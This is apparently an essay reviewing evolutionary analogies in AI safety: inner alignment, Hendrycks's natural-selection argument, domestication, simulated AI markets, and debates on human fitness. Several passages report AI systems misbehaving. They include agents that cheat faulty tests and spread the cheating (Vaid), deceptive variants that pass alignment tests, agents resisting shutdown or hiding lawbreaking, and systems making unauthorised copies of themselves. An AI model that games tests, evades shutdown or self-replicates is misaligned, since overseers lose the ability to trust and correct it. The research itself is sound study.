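Lehman (2019) works in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs and designs by varying them and keeping the best. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, he looks to living things for solutions, arguing that biology has solved many of the problems of AI safety, "at least in some abstract sense". For example, a robot might break a valuable vase on its way across a room because its objective specifies only the destination. Social animals also have to pursue their goals without ruining things for others. Bees do this by fixed conventions, while humans have empathy, moral instincts and language, which help them understand what someone who asks for a favour would and wouldn't want.

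Another problem is how to explore without making a fatal mistake. Curiosity makes animals explore, and fear holds them back. Engineers have tried a crude equivalent, in which a learning system stores its catastrophic actions and rehearses them. The hypothesis that this reduces accidents no longer depends on the analogy with animals, because anyone can test whether such a system has fewer of them.

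The process that produced fear is a much less attractive model. Animals became cautious through selection because the reckless ones died, and a developer whose robots work among people can't safely use that method.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, are more explicit about which part of evolution they want to copy. They propose training AI systems on tasks in roughly the order our ancestors met them. A system would learn to move and sense its surroundings, then deal with predators and prey, then cooperate, and then use tools. They want to keep this progression from simple to complex but replace evolution's method of search with gradient descent. They would also let each generation of systems inherit what the previous one had learned, which animals can't do through their genes.

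They hope to get rid of what they call alien errors, mistakes that no human or animal would make. An image classifier may label a cow on sand as a camel because it relies too much on the background. Animals had to pick out moving predators and prey from the background long before humans began labeling photographs. A system first trained to do the same might make mistakes more like human ones.

Mineault and colleagues illustrate the benefit of intermediate stages with a search through a branching tree. Finding one particular endpoint after 20 left-or-right choices could mean trying $2^{20}$ paths, or about a million. If four known waypoints divide the route into five stretches of four choices each, the search takes at most

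$$5\times 2^4=80$$

attempts. The saving depends on knowing that the waypoints lie on the route to the system you want, and evolution's waypoints led to humans, along with everything else that is alive. The comparison is also with blind search, whereas gradient descent gets some guidance at every step.

Mineault and colleagues propose to test whether systems with this training cope better with unfamiliar backgrounds, and whether their mistakes resemble those of people. An experimenter could run both tests without believing anything about evolution. It is harder to test their further claim that systems which have gone through similar stages will share basic social machinery with us, as dogs do, and so will be easier to align with human values. But humans share all of these stages with one another and, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, still go to war.

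### What the comparison led people to find and to miss

If evolution is only a source of hypotheses, it has to be judged by how useful those hypotheses are. It led people to ask whether a trained system's goal matches its training objective, and Hubinger and colleagues turned that question into claims that later researchers could test on trained models.

Deceptive alignment seems to owe much less to evolution. Our ancestors didn't know about natural selection, so none of them behaved well in order to stop it from changing their goals. Hubinger and colleagues instead connect the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

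The human example may also have drawn attention away from other dangers, such as reward-seeking, which has no counterpart in people who use contraception. Carlsmith says that Hubinger's later account of how scheming arises seems to neglect reward-seekers. The human example also leads people to picture a mind with a definite goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. It would be hard to show that the human example caused either the neglect of reward-seekers or the assumption of a coherent objective.

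Evolution can also suggest opposite hypotheses about the same thing. Mineault and colleagues want to give AI systems a genomic bottleneck, which would force each generation to pass on its knowledge in a very compressed form. They think this compression filters out odd errors. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the same compression may have pushed evolution towards inner optimisers and made it harder to produce humans who cared about genetic fitness. Both suggestions are reasonable, and only an experiment could show which effect would be larger in a neural network.

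Critics also object that "only a heuristic" is too convenient a label. A writer can alarm readers with the story of contraception and ice cream, then decline to defend the comparison on the grounds that the argument never depended on it. *Against most AI risk analogies* accuses people who worry about AI of a double standard, because they are quick to criticize comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps but don't give comparisons with chimpanzees the same scrutiny. It agrees with one of these criticisms, Ajeya Cotra's objection that people wrote the code that determines what Google Maps looks like, whereas nobody writes an AI system that way. In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope likewise objects to attempts to "rescue" evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

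Defenders answer that the evolution story helps people notice features of training that are easy to overlook, such as the fact that it rewards behaviour whatever the motive. Once people have noticed these features, they can set evolution aside and think about AI directly. Mowshowitz adds that if we could not cite cases whose causes we understood, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases.

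This is a fair defence for writers who would be just as confident without the human example, but those who would be less confident are using it as evidence and have to defend the comparison. Where a disclaimer appears also matters. Hubinger and colleagues put theirs in a footnote and the example of childless humans in the main text, so readers are more likely to remember the example than the disclaimer.

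## The view that selection theory applies directly to populations of AI systems

Writers who use evolution only to suggest hypotheses can set it aside once they have something to test. Other researchers hold that evolutionary theory applies directly to AI, just as it applies to wolves and strands of RNA, because AI systems form a population that meets the conditions for natural selection, or soon will. If they are right, applying the theory doesn't require showing that a neural network resembles an organism.

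The claim is about many systems that compete for users, money and computing power from one version to the next. Whether gradient descent counts as selection within a single training run is a separate question. The danger also differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which training gives a system the wrong goals. On this view, even if some developers trained their systems exactly as they intended, the systems of less careful developers would spread faster.

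### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI agents. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals will want AI agents for different jobs. He expects differences in fitness because people will adopt some agents more than others and developers will imitate the successful ones.

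Hendrycks replaces heredity with a looser condition, "retention", which requires only that each generation resemble the one before it. Developers meet this condition when they customise an earlier model, and even when they train a new one from scratch, because they reuse architectures and data that worked. Hendrycks also counts cases where one agent designs another or imitates another's behaviour.

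His example from outside AI is the web browser. Google Chrome gained features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and users moved to it. Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, is built on the same technology as Chrome.

The example shows that the conditions are easy to meet. Most products on a competitive market meet them, yet nobody expects browsers to act against their users. The argument therefore depends on the claim that selection leads to selfishness.

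The economist Robin Hanson makes a related claim, that the word "descendant" applies literally to AI systems. They come from us and inherit much of our culture, though none of our DNA. Lewontin's conditions don't require DNA, so this is a reasonable use of the word. But calling AI systems descendants doesn't settle whether we should welcome them. Hendrycks criticises technologists who see AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, arguing that evolution doesn't aim at anyone's good. It has produced arms races of claws, shells and toxins that often leave a species no better off than its ancestors.

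Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks thinks AI agents could gain in similar ways. An agent whose instructions are "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose instructions are "don't break the law", so it does better whenever breaking the law would help it and go unnoticed. An agent that a company can't easily switch off, because daily operations depend on it, is more likely to survive and be copied. An agent that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful.

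The lawbreaking and the false usefulness help an agent spread only if they go unnoticed. If customers and courts could see which agents broke the law, the agent with the stricter instructions might well spread faster. Hendrycks's own list of traits that would help an AI spread begins with being useful. So which systems spread depends on who decides what gets copied, and on how much they can see of the systems' behavior.

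### Breeding or the wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Their main example is dog breeding, which also meets the conditions and so counts as natural selection by Lewontin's definition. But people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and many breeds became meek. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with this broad definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

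Boudry and Friederich adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variations are small, copying is accurate but imperfect, and offspring inherit from only a few parents. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow from their rivals, so the lines of descent become tangled. Biologists call such borrowing horizontal transmission, and it is common among bacteria. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with some understanding of AI choose which changes to try and which systems to keep.

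They consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI, though even an army wouldn't want a weapon that turns on its owner.

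Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not undermine this control, since aviation and nuclear power became safer as they developed. In his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry attributes this to passengers who avoid unsafe airlines and a public that fears radiation. These examples favour their argument because a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI system that misleads its users could look like a good product for years.

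Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish system might act tame to pass selection. They reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since a system that hides selfish aims must already have them. They also think the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This reply is only partly convincing. If testers keep removing the faults they can see, the ones they can't see remain, so selection can favour hidden faults even when no system hides them on purpose.

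Boudry admits that domesticated dogs still bite and cattle still kick when distressed, because breeders never fully removed the instincts of their wild ancestors. He suspects that even the comparison with domestication overstates how much AI resembles an animal, since blind selection never shaped AI. But if Hanson is right about descent, the people whose writing language models learned from are something like the models' wild ancestors. Experiments are needed to find out whether the models picked up human drives along with human language.

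Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. Superintelligent systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They note that even then, systems with foresight might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, which people control, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which nobody controls. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they want regulators to restrict replication and to treat model variants as genetic material. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought the ecosystem scenario was further away than they suggested.

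Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They grant that evolution didn't cause this copying, but say the copying makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

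### A market of language models

Breeders made dogs friendly by selecting for friendliness, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), selection changed a trait that the market's rules did not mention.

Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers were free, but every token of output cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one used by one of the five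 most profitable agents. Prompts therefore varied, new agents inherited them, and profitable prompts were copied more often.

A control group had no prices. Two agents chosen at random disappeared each round, and random survivors supplied the new prompts.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
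| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors' prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Wrong answers carried no penalty, and accuracy collapsed because the model is much worse at arithmetic when it doesn't write out its working. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from one founder. The changes in the control group weren't statistically significant, but they were towards longer and more accurate answers, so the rewriting itself can't explain the collapse.

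The agents didn't know the rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming. This is literally natural selection, although the experimenters built the population to meet its conditions. Real companies may not discard and copy agents so mechanically. But the result makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring, because people can control which agents reproduce and still get a trait they didn't want if it is linked to one they pay for.

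### When helping humans pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, used a mathematical model to ask when selection would favour AI systems that give up some of their own resources to help people. The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage, such as a family of models. An aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed instance uses everything to make more copies.

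Most cycles of training and deployment are normal, but with probability $p$ a shared failure hits the whole lineage, for example through a flaw in the weights that all its instances use. Instances then need someone to restore them. On average, each instance passes on the following number of instances to the next cycle.

| | Normal cycle | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | $m(1-c+sB)$ | $sh_H+h_A$ |
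| Self-directed instance | $m(1+(1-s)B)$ | $(1-s)h_H+h_A$ |

- $m$ is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance can pay for in a normal cycle without human help.
- $c$ is the fraction of this that an aligned instance gives up by serving humans.
- $B$ is the reward that humans give in normal cycles, as a fraction of $m$.
- $s$ is the accuracy of human support. Humans support an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$.
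- $h_H$ is what an instance gains after a failure if humans restore it, and $h_A$ is what it gains from the lineage's own ability to recover.

Lo and Zhao define $r=2s-1$, which is 0 if humans support the two kinds equally often and 1 if they never make a mistake. They assume that $h_H$ is above zero and prove that selection favours a lineage with no aligned instances if $s=1/2$. It favours one with only aligned instances if $s>1/2$ and

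$$rB\ge c$$

Suppose serving humans uses a tenth of an instance's resources, so $c=0.1$, and humans are right 90 percent of the time, so $r=0.8$. The reward $B$ then has to be at least 0.125. If humans are right only 60 percent of the time, it has to be at least 0.5.

When $s=1/2$, both kinds get the same support, but only the aligned kind bears the cost of the service. This holds even if the service makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, because the self-directed lineages share that benefit. Lo and Zhao compare their condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, with the accuracy of human support in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

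If support is targeted but the reward doesn't cover the cost, selection may still favour some alignment as insurance against shared failures. Suppose there is no reward in normal cycles, targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot recover alone. A purely self-directed lineage would then die out at the first shared failure, and the best share of aligned instances is $p/c$ (or all of them, if $p$ exceeds $c$). With a failure in 2 percent of cycles and a cost of 10 percent, the best share is one instance in five. With these figures, the share falls to zero once the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans provide. Even without that capacity, the share is zero unless humans target support correctly more than about 86 percent of the time.

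Lo and Zhao then let human behaviour change. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, but people may benefit from the results even if they don't check. If so, the people who check disappear from the population, and alignment is lost. Penalties don't solve the problem either, because when evaluators make mistakes, very strong penalties can favour systems that only look compliant or that evade control.

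The proof's relevance depends on how realistic its assumptions are. In the basic model, humans can only give or withhold support, whereas real developers can also retrain a system that misbehaves. The model also treats careful checking as a trait that people inherit, although a government or a company could decide to start checking next month. The condition seems more robust, and it makes the argument from dog breeding more precise. Breeders could select for friendly dogs because they could tell which dogs bit people, and $s$ measures how well humans can make the same kind of distinction among AI systems.

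### Variants that pass the tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations in which evaluators are easier to fool. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. A deceptive belief looks good on the test but does harm. The models have no intentions, and those with higher test scores leave more copies.

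In the simplest version, about 35 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive when looking good was unrelated to doing good, and none were when the two matched perfectly. Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. Even when only 10 percent came from the deceptive group, about 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of these probably came from the neutral group, which also contains beliefs that look good and do slight harm, so the 10 and 32 percent figures don't measure quite the same thing.

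The last version added safeguards. Evaluators who steadily improved at recognising harmful beliefs cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs didn't raise scores significantly and slightly reduced the good the models did. Only the combination of both safeguards with random changes to the models' inherited beliefs reduced deception (by 8.7 points) and increased the good done, while scores stayed about the same.

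Better detection reduced deception on its own, which qualifies Eicher's conclusion that no single safeguard is enough. Eicher counts the lower scores as an economic loss, since high scores get a model used. But a better test should stop giving models credit for beliefs that only looked good, so the fall in scores is partly a sign that the test is working. Eicher also didn't try the two safeguards together without the random changes, so it is unclear which parts of the combination were necessary.

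The simulation helps answer Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity. Deceptive variants can spread through a population with no selfish agents, as long as the people choosing between them rely on imperfect tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All this work assumes or builds in a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows behaviour passing between AI agents that have no parents or offspring. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated the test. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed and "rejected" if it hadn't.

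In teams that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 94 percent of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, as 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every one.

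Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after that to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

This copying counts as heredity under Hendrycks's definition, because he lists imitation as one of the ways AI agents could meet the condition. It also resembles the process Kulveit described in early humans, in which ideas were copied from brain to brain. On this view, the cheats reproduce and the agents are only their hosts. Cheats vary, pass from agent to agent, and spread better with some labels than with others. In one experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96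 to 68 percent.

There are good reasons to hesitate before calling this heredity, though, since heredity requires that one agent gets the trait from another. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so they took over an idea or a sense of permission rather than the code itself. Some cheated without any example to follow. Of 68 agents working alone with an empty record, 30 cheated when their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Two agents may therefore behave alike because they read the same cue, just as two plants may be short because they grow in the same poor soil.

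The trait also didn't last long. Within one conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, against 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Selection needs traits to persist long enough for small differences to add up, and this one usually vanished with the conversation or the task. The cheating Vaid observed spread more like an infection than an inherited disease, and Boudry and Friederich would class it as horizontal transmission.

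The cheating could become heritable if developers used the agents' work to train later models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. Vaid's agents all had fixed weights, so the experiments didn't test this. Training only on accepted work wouldn't be a safeguard, because the cheats that spread best in Vaid's teams were the ones the automated check had accepted.

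## Did evolution fail to give humans its goal?

The argument that AI systems themselves undergo natural selection doesn't depend on what humans want, but the better-known argument about training does. According to that argument, selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people want other things. Biologists disagree about whether selection did this, and writers on AI disagree about whether wanting other things counts as a failure.

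### What inclusive fitness counts

If relatives never affected one another, biologists could measure an organism's success by counting its offspring. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, points out that this can go wrong once relatives interact. A gene can then spread through the family members its bearer helps, even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in the 1960s. Selection favours a helpful trait if

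$$rb-c>0$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the trait costs its bearer, $b$ is the number it adds to a relative's family, and $r$ is relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose an inherited tendency leads people to give up one child so that a sister can raise three more. Then $\tfrac12\times3-1=0.5$, and the tendency spreads. If people do the same for a cousin, the sum is $\tfrac18\times3-1=-0.625$, and the tendency dies out. It would spread only if the cousin gained more than eight children.

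Inclusive fitness turns this rule into a total for one individual. Suppose a woman raises three children, one of whom survives only because her brother made an unusual sacrifice. She also helps a sister raise four children who would otherwise have died. Her total is the two children she would have raised without her brother's help plus half of her sister's four, which makes four. The third child counts toward her brother's total, at half weight.

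The subtraction keeps biologists from counting some children twice. Suppose a gene makes people give up one child to add 1.5 children to their siblings' families. By Hamilton's rule the sum is $\tfrac12\times1.5-1=-0.25$, so the gene should disappear. If you also credit carriers with the extra children they get from their siblings' help, the sum becomes $1.5-1=0.5$, and you wrongly expect the gene to spread. Wild and West (2026) use population genetics to confirm the first answer in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*.

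### Whether selection maximises it

Hamilton concluded that organisms should behave as if they were trying to maximize this total. According to Levin and Grafen's *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), most biologists who study behaviour have worked on that assumption for nearly forty years. Woodford's *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (2019) describes how Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature* in 2010, and how 137 scientists signed a reply. Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) quotes one side as saying that the rule "almost never holds" and the other as saying that inclusive fitness is as general as the theory of natural selection itself.

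Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, shows that the two sides are partly talking about different things. In its most general form, Hamilton's rule is always true, because biologists calculate $r$, $b$ and $c$ from the same data as the change they are describing. Birch compares this to a US presidential election, where "she won" and "she got at least 270 electoral votes" report the same result. The rule is useful for organising explanations, but it predicts nothing. Van Veelen derives a whole family of similar rules that are true of any population, and concludes that a rule's truth isn't enough to make it the right description of a particular species.

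Inclusive fitness as a property of an individual is a much stronger idea, because it assumes that the effects of different animals' behaviour add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear whose total should include the extra meat. Birch gives the example of an animal that calls out when it sees a predator. Calling gives away its position, so it benefits less from the calls of others. The value of a call therefore depends on whether the listener also calls.

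Birch thinks the assumption is still good enough when selection acts on tiny differences. If a mutant calls one percentage point more often than its neighbours, the direct effects are proportional to 0.01, while the troublesome interaction between two such mutants is proportional to $0.01^2$, or 0.0001. Hamilton believed that complex traits build up from small changes like this. Where that is right, inclusive fitness provides a constant standard of improvement, even if selection favours self-interest at one stage and help for relatives at another.

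But a standard for improvement doesn't ensure that improvement continues until nothing better is possible. The environment may change too quickly, useful variants may vanish by chance, or the way genes combine to produce a trait may limit improvement. Birch therefore treats the claim that organisms maximise inclusive fitness as a conjecture that may hold in some populations some of the time.

The dispute continues. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions want to replace Hamilton's measure with "folk inclusive fitness", which leaves out the subtraction. Wild and West reply that selection can maximise something only if the organism controls it and selection favours genes that increase it. They argue that the folk version meets neither condition.

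The debate over whether organisms maximize inclusive fitness doesn't matter much for the question about humans. Even the most committed defenders of the idea say only that organisms look *as if* they had this goal. A termite worker that spends its life raising the queen's offspring fits the theory well without any idea of relatedness. So neither side gives us a reason to expect an animal to *want* inclusive fitness. The critics do cast doubt on the phrase "evolution's goal", which may be shorthand for something much less consistent.

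### Organisms that execute adaptations

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". AI writers often repeat this line. An adaptation is a trait that selection built because of its effects. They meant that an animal acts on the adaptations it inherited, without checking whether they still serve its genes.

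The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* explains this with taste buds. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because taste buds respond to the foods that were valuable when calories were scarce.

Symons (1990) insists in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) go further in *The Past Explains the Present*, arguing that present selection pressures explain nothing about how organisms are now designed. In their view, an animal behaves adaptively today only because past selection built its machinery and the present still resembles the past in the ways that machinery depends on.

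If they are right, humans aren't a special case. Every animal pursues things that once went along with fitness but may stop doing so when its environment changes. Humans differ in that they can understand fitness and change their environment so fast. This strongly supports the claim that selection doesn't normally produce animals that want what it favoured. It gives less support to the idea that something went wrong with humans, since they never evolved a wish for genetic success that they later lost.

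### The case for failure

Soares's argument needs only two facts, that selection favoured genetic success and that people who understand this still don't pursue it. The usual evidence for the second is contraception, but sperm donation is better evidence because donors can have descendants without having to raise them. Some serial donors have hundreds of offspring. A man with two children who had 200 more by donation would have about a hundred times as many for a few hours of his time, yet hardly any men donate.

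Soares also imagines that somebody could replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculation that did the same job better, for example by leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, while keeping you just as attractive to partners. Most people would refuse, though somebody who cared only about genetic success should agree. Soares concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have made it. But that concession is about human nature in the environment where it evolved, which had no sperm banks.

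Low birth rates are the most familiar evidence that humans don't have evolution's goal. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.3 children each on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 to hold steady, and more than half of countries are below that. Comparing birth rates with those of the distant past can mislead, because women then had more births but lost many more of the children. Two children who both survive may leave as many descendants as six who mostly die. Still, the decline has generally gone furthest in rich countries, where parents could most easily raise large families, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted as many descendants as possible.

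In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, and hopes that people will one day stop depending on DNA altogether. This is one person's evidence about what people hope for, though it would be surprising if many people wanted a world of their own copies. Some people do pursue descendants above everything else, but they are rare enough to be famous. TekhneMakre's best candidate is Genghis Khan.

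### Sotala's objection about the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that people who say evolution failed are wrong about what it was selecting for. He begins with a moth breeder who likes pale moths. Colour depends on one gene, which has a pale version and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

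| | Copies before | Copies after | Copies after per copy before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale version | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark version | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The last column gives the fitness of each version, which measures how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be strange to call fitness the aim, since whatever the breeder preferred would have had the higher number. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the choosing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when factory soot blackened the cities, because birds could see them less easily, and pale ones came back when the air was cleaner. Selection favoured first one colour and then the other, and "fitness" is only a name for how well each was doing at the time.

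Selection can even make a population worse at reproducing. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so tree-like plants spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, spend energy on trunks, and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

If selection had no single target, we should ask whether people still have the particular drives it favoured. Sotala thinks they mostly do. People want food, sex, status and stories, and most of them want children. He cites a 2022 study in which 78 percent of people had children or wanted them. He also doubts that small families are a modern aberration. Foragers have long had fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers, and some foraging societies have limited their numbers by infanticide. On this account, people have always weighed children against other things, and how they do so has changed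 with their circumstances.

Sotala argues that selection gave people competing drives, and that those drives have survived enormous changes in human ability. Developers who train an AI towards one constant objective might therefore expect it to keep that objective even more reliably.

### What survives a change of wording

Sotala's critics had two answers. The first defends the idea that fitness was the target. A breeder chooses which moths breed to suit an existing preference. In the wild, soot and birds affect which colours spread. Different colours spread at different times, but always because they help moths survive and reproduce. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against other programs, the tactics that win change as its opponents improve, but the objective is still to win. Sotala replied that the moths and the program are less alike than this suggests. The program's reward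 always pushes it towards winning positions, whereas selection may favour a trait in one century and its opposite in another.

The more important answer accepts, for the sake of argument, that selection favoured only particular drives and that "fitness" is a loose label for their common effect. Humans still have those drives, but their effects have changed, because the desire for sex no longer reliably produces children. The concern about inner alignment requires only that a drive's effects can change in this way. If an AI has a drive that produces helpful behaviour during training, the same drive could produce different behaviour afterwards, even if nothing in the AI has changed.

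Sotala accepted that argument. He said he was disputing a stronger claim, that the human record gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to move so far from its objective that it becomes almost unrecognisable. That narrowed the disagreement to how far a drive can shift a creature's behaviour when its surroundings change.

Some drives, such as blinking, are barely separable from the behaviour they produce. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, determine almost nothing about what to do. One of Sotala's critics pointed out that for most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then, very quickly on an evolutionary timescale, people wiped out smallpox. The old drives motivated this, but no one could have predicted it from watching our ancestors. Sotala answered that our ancestors would have understood it, and would have cheered if you told them about a group of people who found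 a magic that destroyed a disease for ever. If AI systems extended their drives in that way, he thinks, we would generally be happy with the result.

This reply works well for medicine, which still serves the wish behind it, but less well for food. People who live on sweets are satisfying a hunger their ancestors would recognise, but satisfying it no longer keeps them healthy. So a drive can generalise well by the standard of the creature that has it and badly by the standard of whatever made the drive useful. Care for children has done better than hunger by both standards, because people care about the children themselves and not a sign of them.

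Sotala's optimism about a single objective faces another difficulty. Selection equally favours traits that have the same effect in current conditions. In a cold climate, it favours both thick fur and "thick fur if it's cold and thin fur if it's hot", and the simpler trait may win because the more complicated one brings no advantage until the weather changes. Training for one constant objective removes one source of confusion but still has this weakness, as in the maze where every door was red.

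### Cannell's argument from human numbers

Whether individuals want the right thing is beside the point for Cannell. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he judges evolution by results. He takes its objective to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and points out that there are more than 10,000 times as many of us as of a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence usually made creatures abandon reproduction, we might have expected to find the ruins of other clever species that died out. We have found none. (He admits that we could not have been here to look if our own species had gone that way.)

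On this view it doesn't matter that some people have no children, because most individuals of many species fail to reproduce, and selection works by trying many variants and losing most of them. Cannell says the state of the world is what matters. Over the past 10,000 years humans have reshaped the world to suit their own goals, and the result scores extremely well by the number of copies of human genes, so any gap between those goals and evolution's can't have done much harm.

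TekhneMakre objected that selection within a species favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, not large numbers. A gene whose carriers always have 10 percent more offspring than their neighbours would take over, as the trees did among the bushes, even if it did so much damage to everybody that once all of them carried it, each had 20 percent fewer offspring than before. It might spread even if it drove the species to extinction. Cannell replied that species and groups are also copied and also compete, which weeds out such genes in the long run. TekhneMakre granted that this happens but thought that human design came almost entirely from competition within populations.

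A simpler problem with counting is that it doesn't show what a species wants. A commenter on Cannell's essay who proposed total body mass as the measure noted that cattle beat humans, because we breed them for food. Our own numbers grew because people used tools, farms and medicine to get things they wanted for other reasons. TekhneMakre called this kind of success temporary. Cannell replied that calling it temporary assumes the disaster the argument is supposed to prove, and that only history up to now should count as evidence. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated intentions are already evidence, and that many of them point away from making more DNA.

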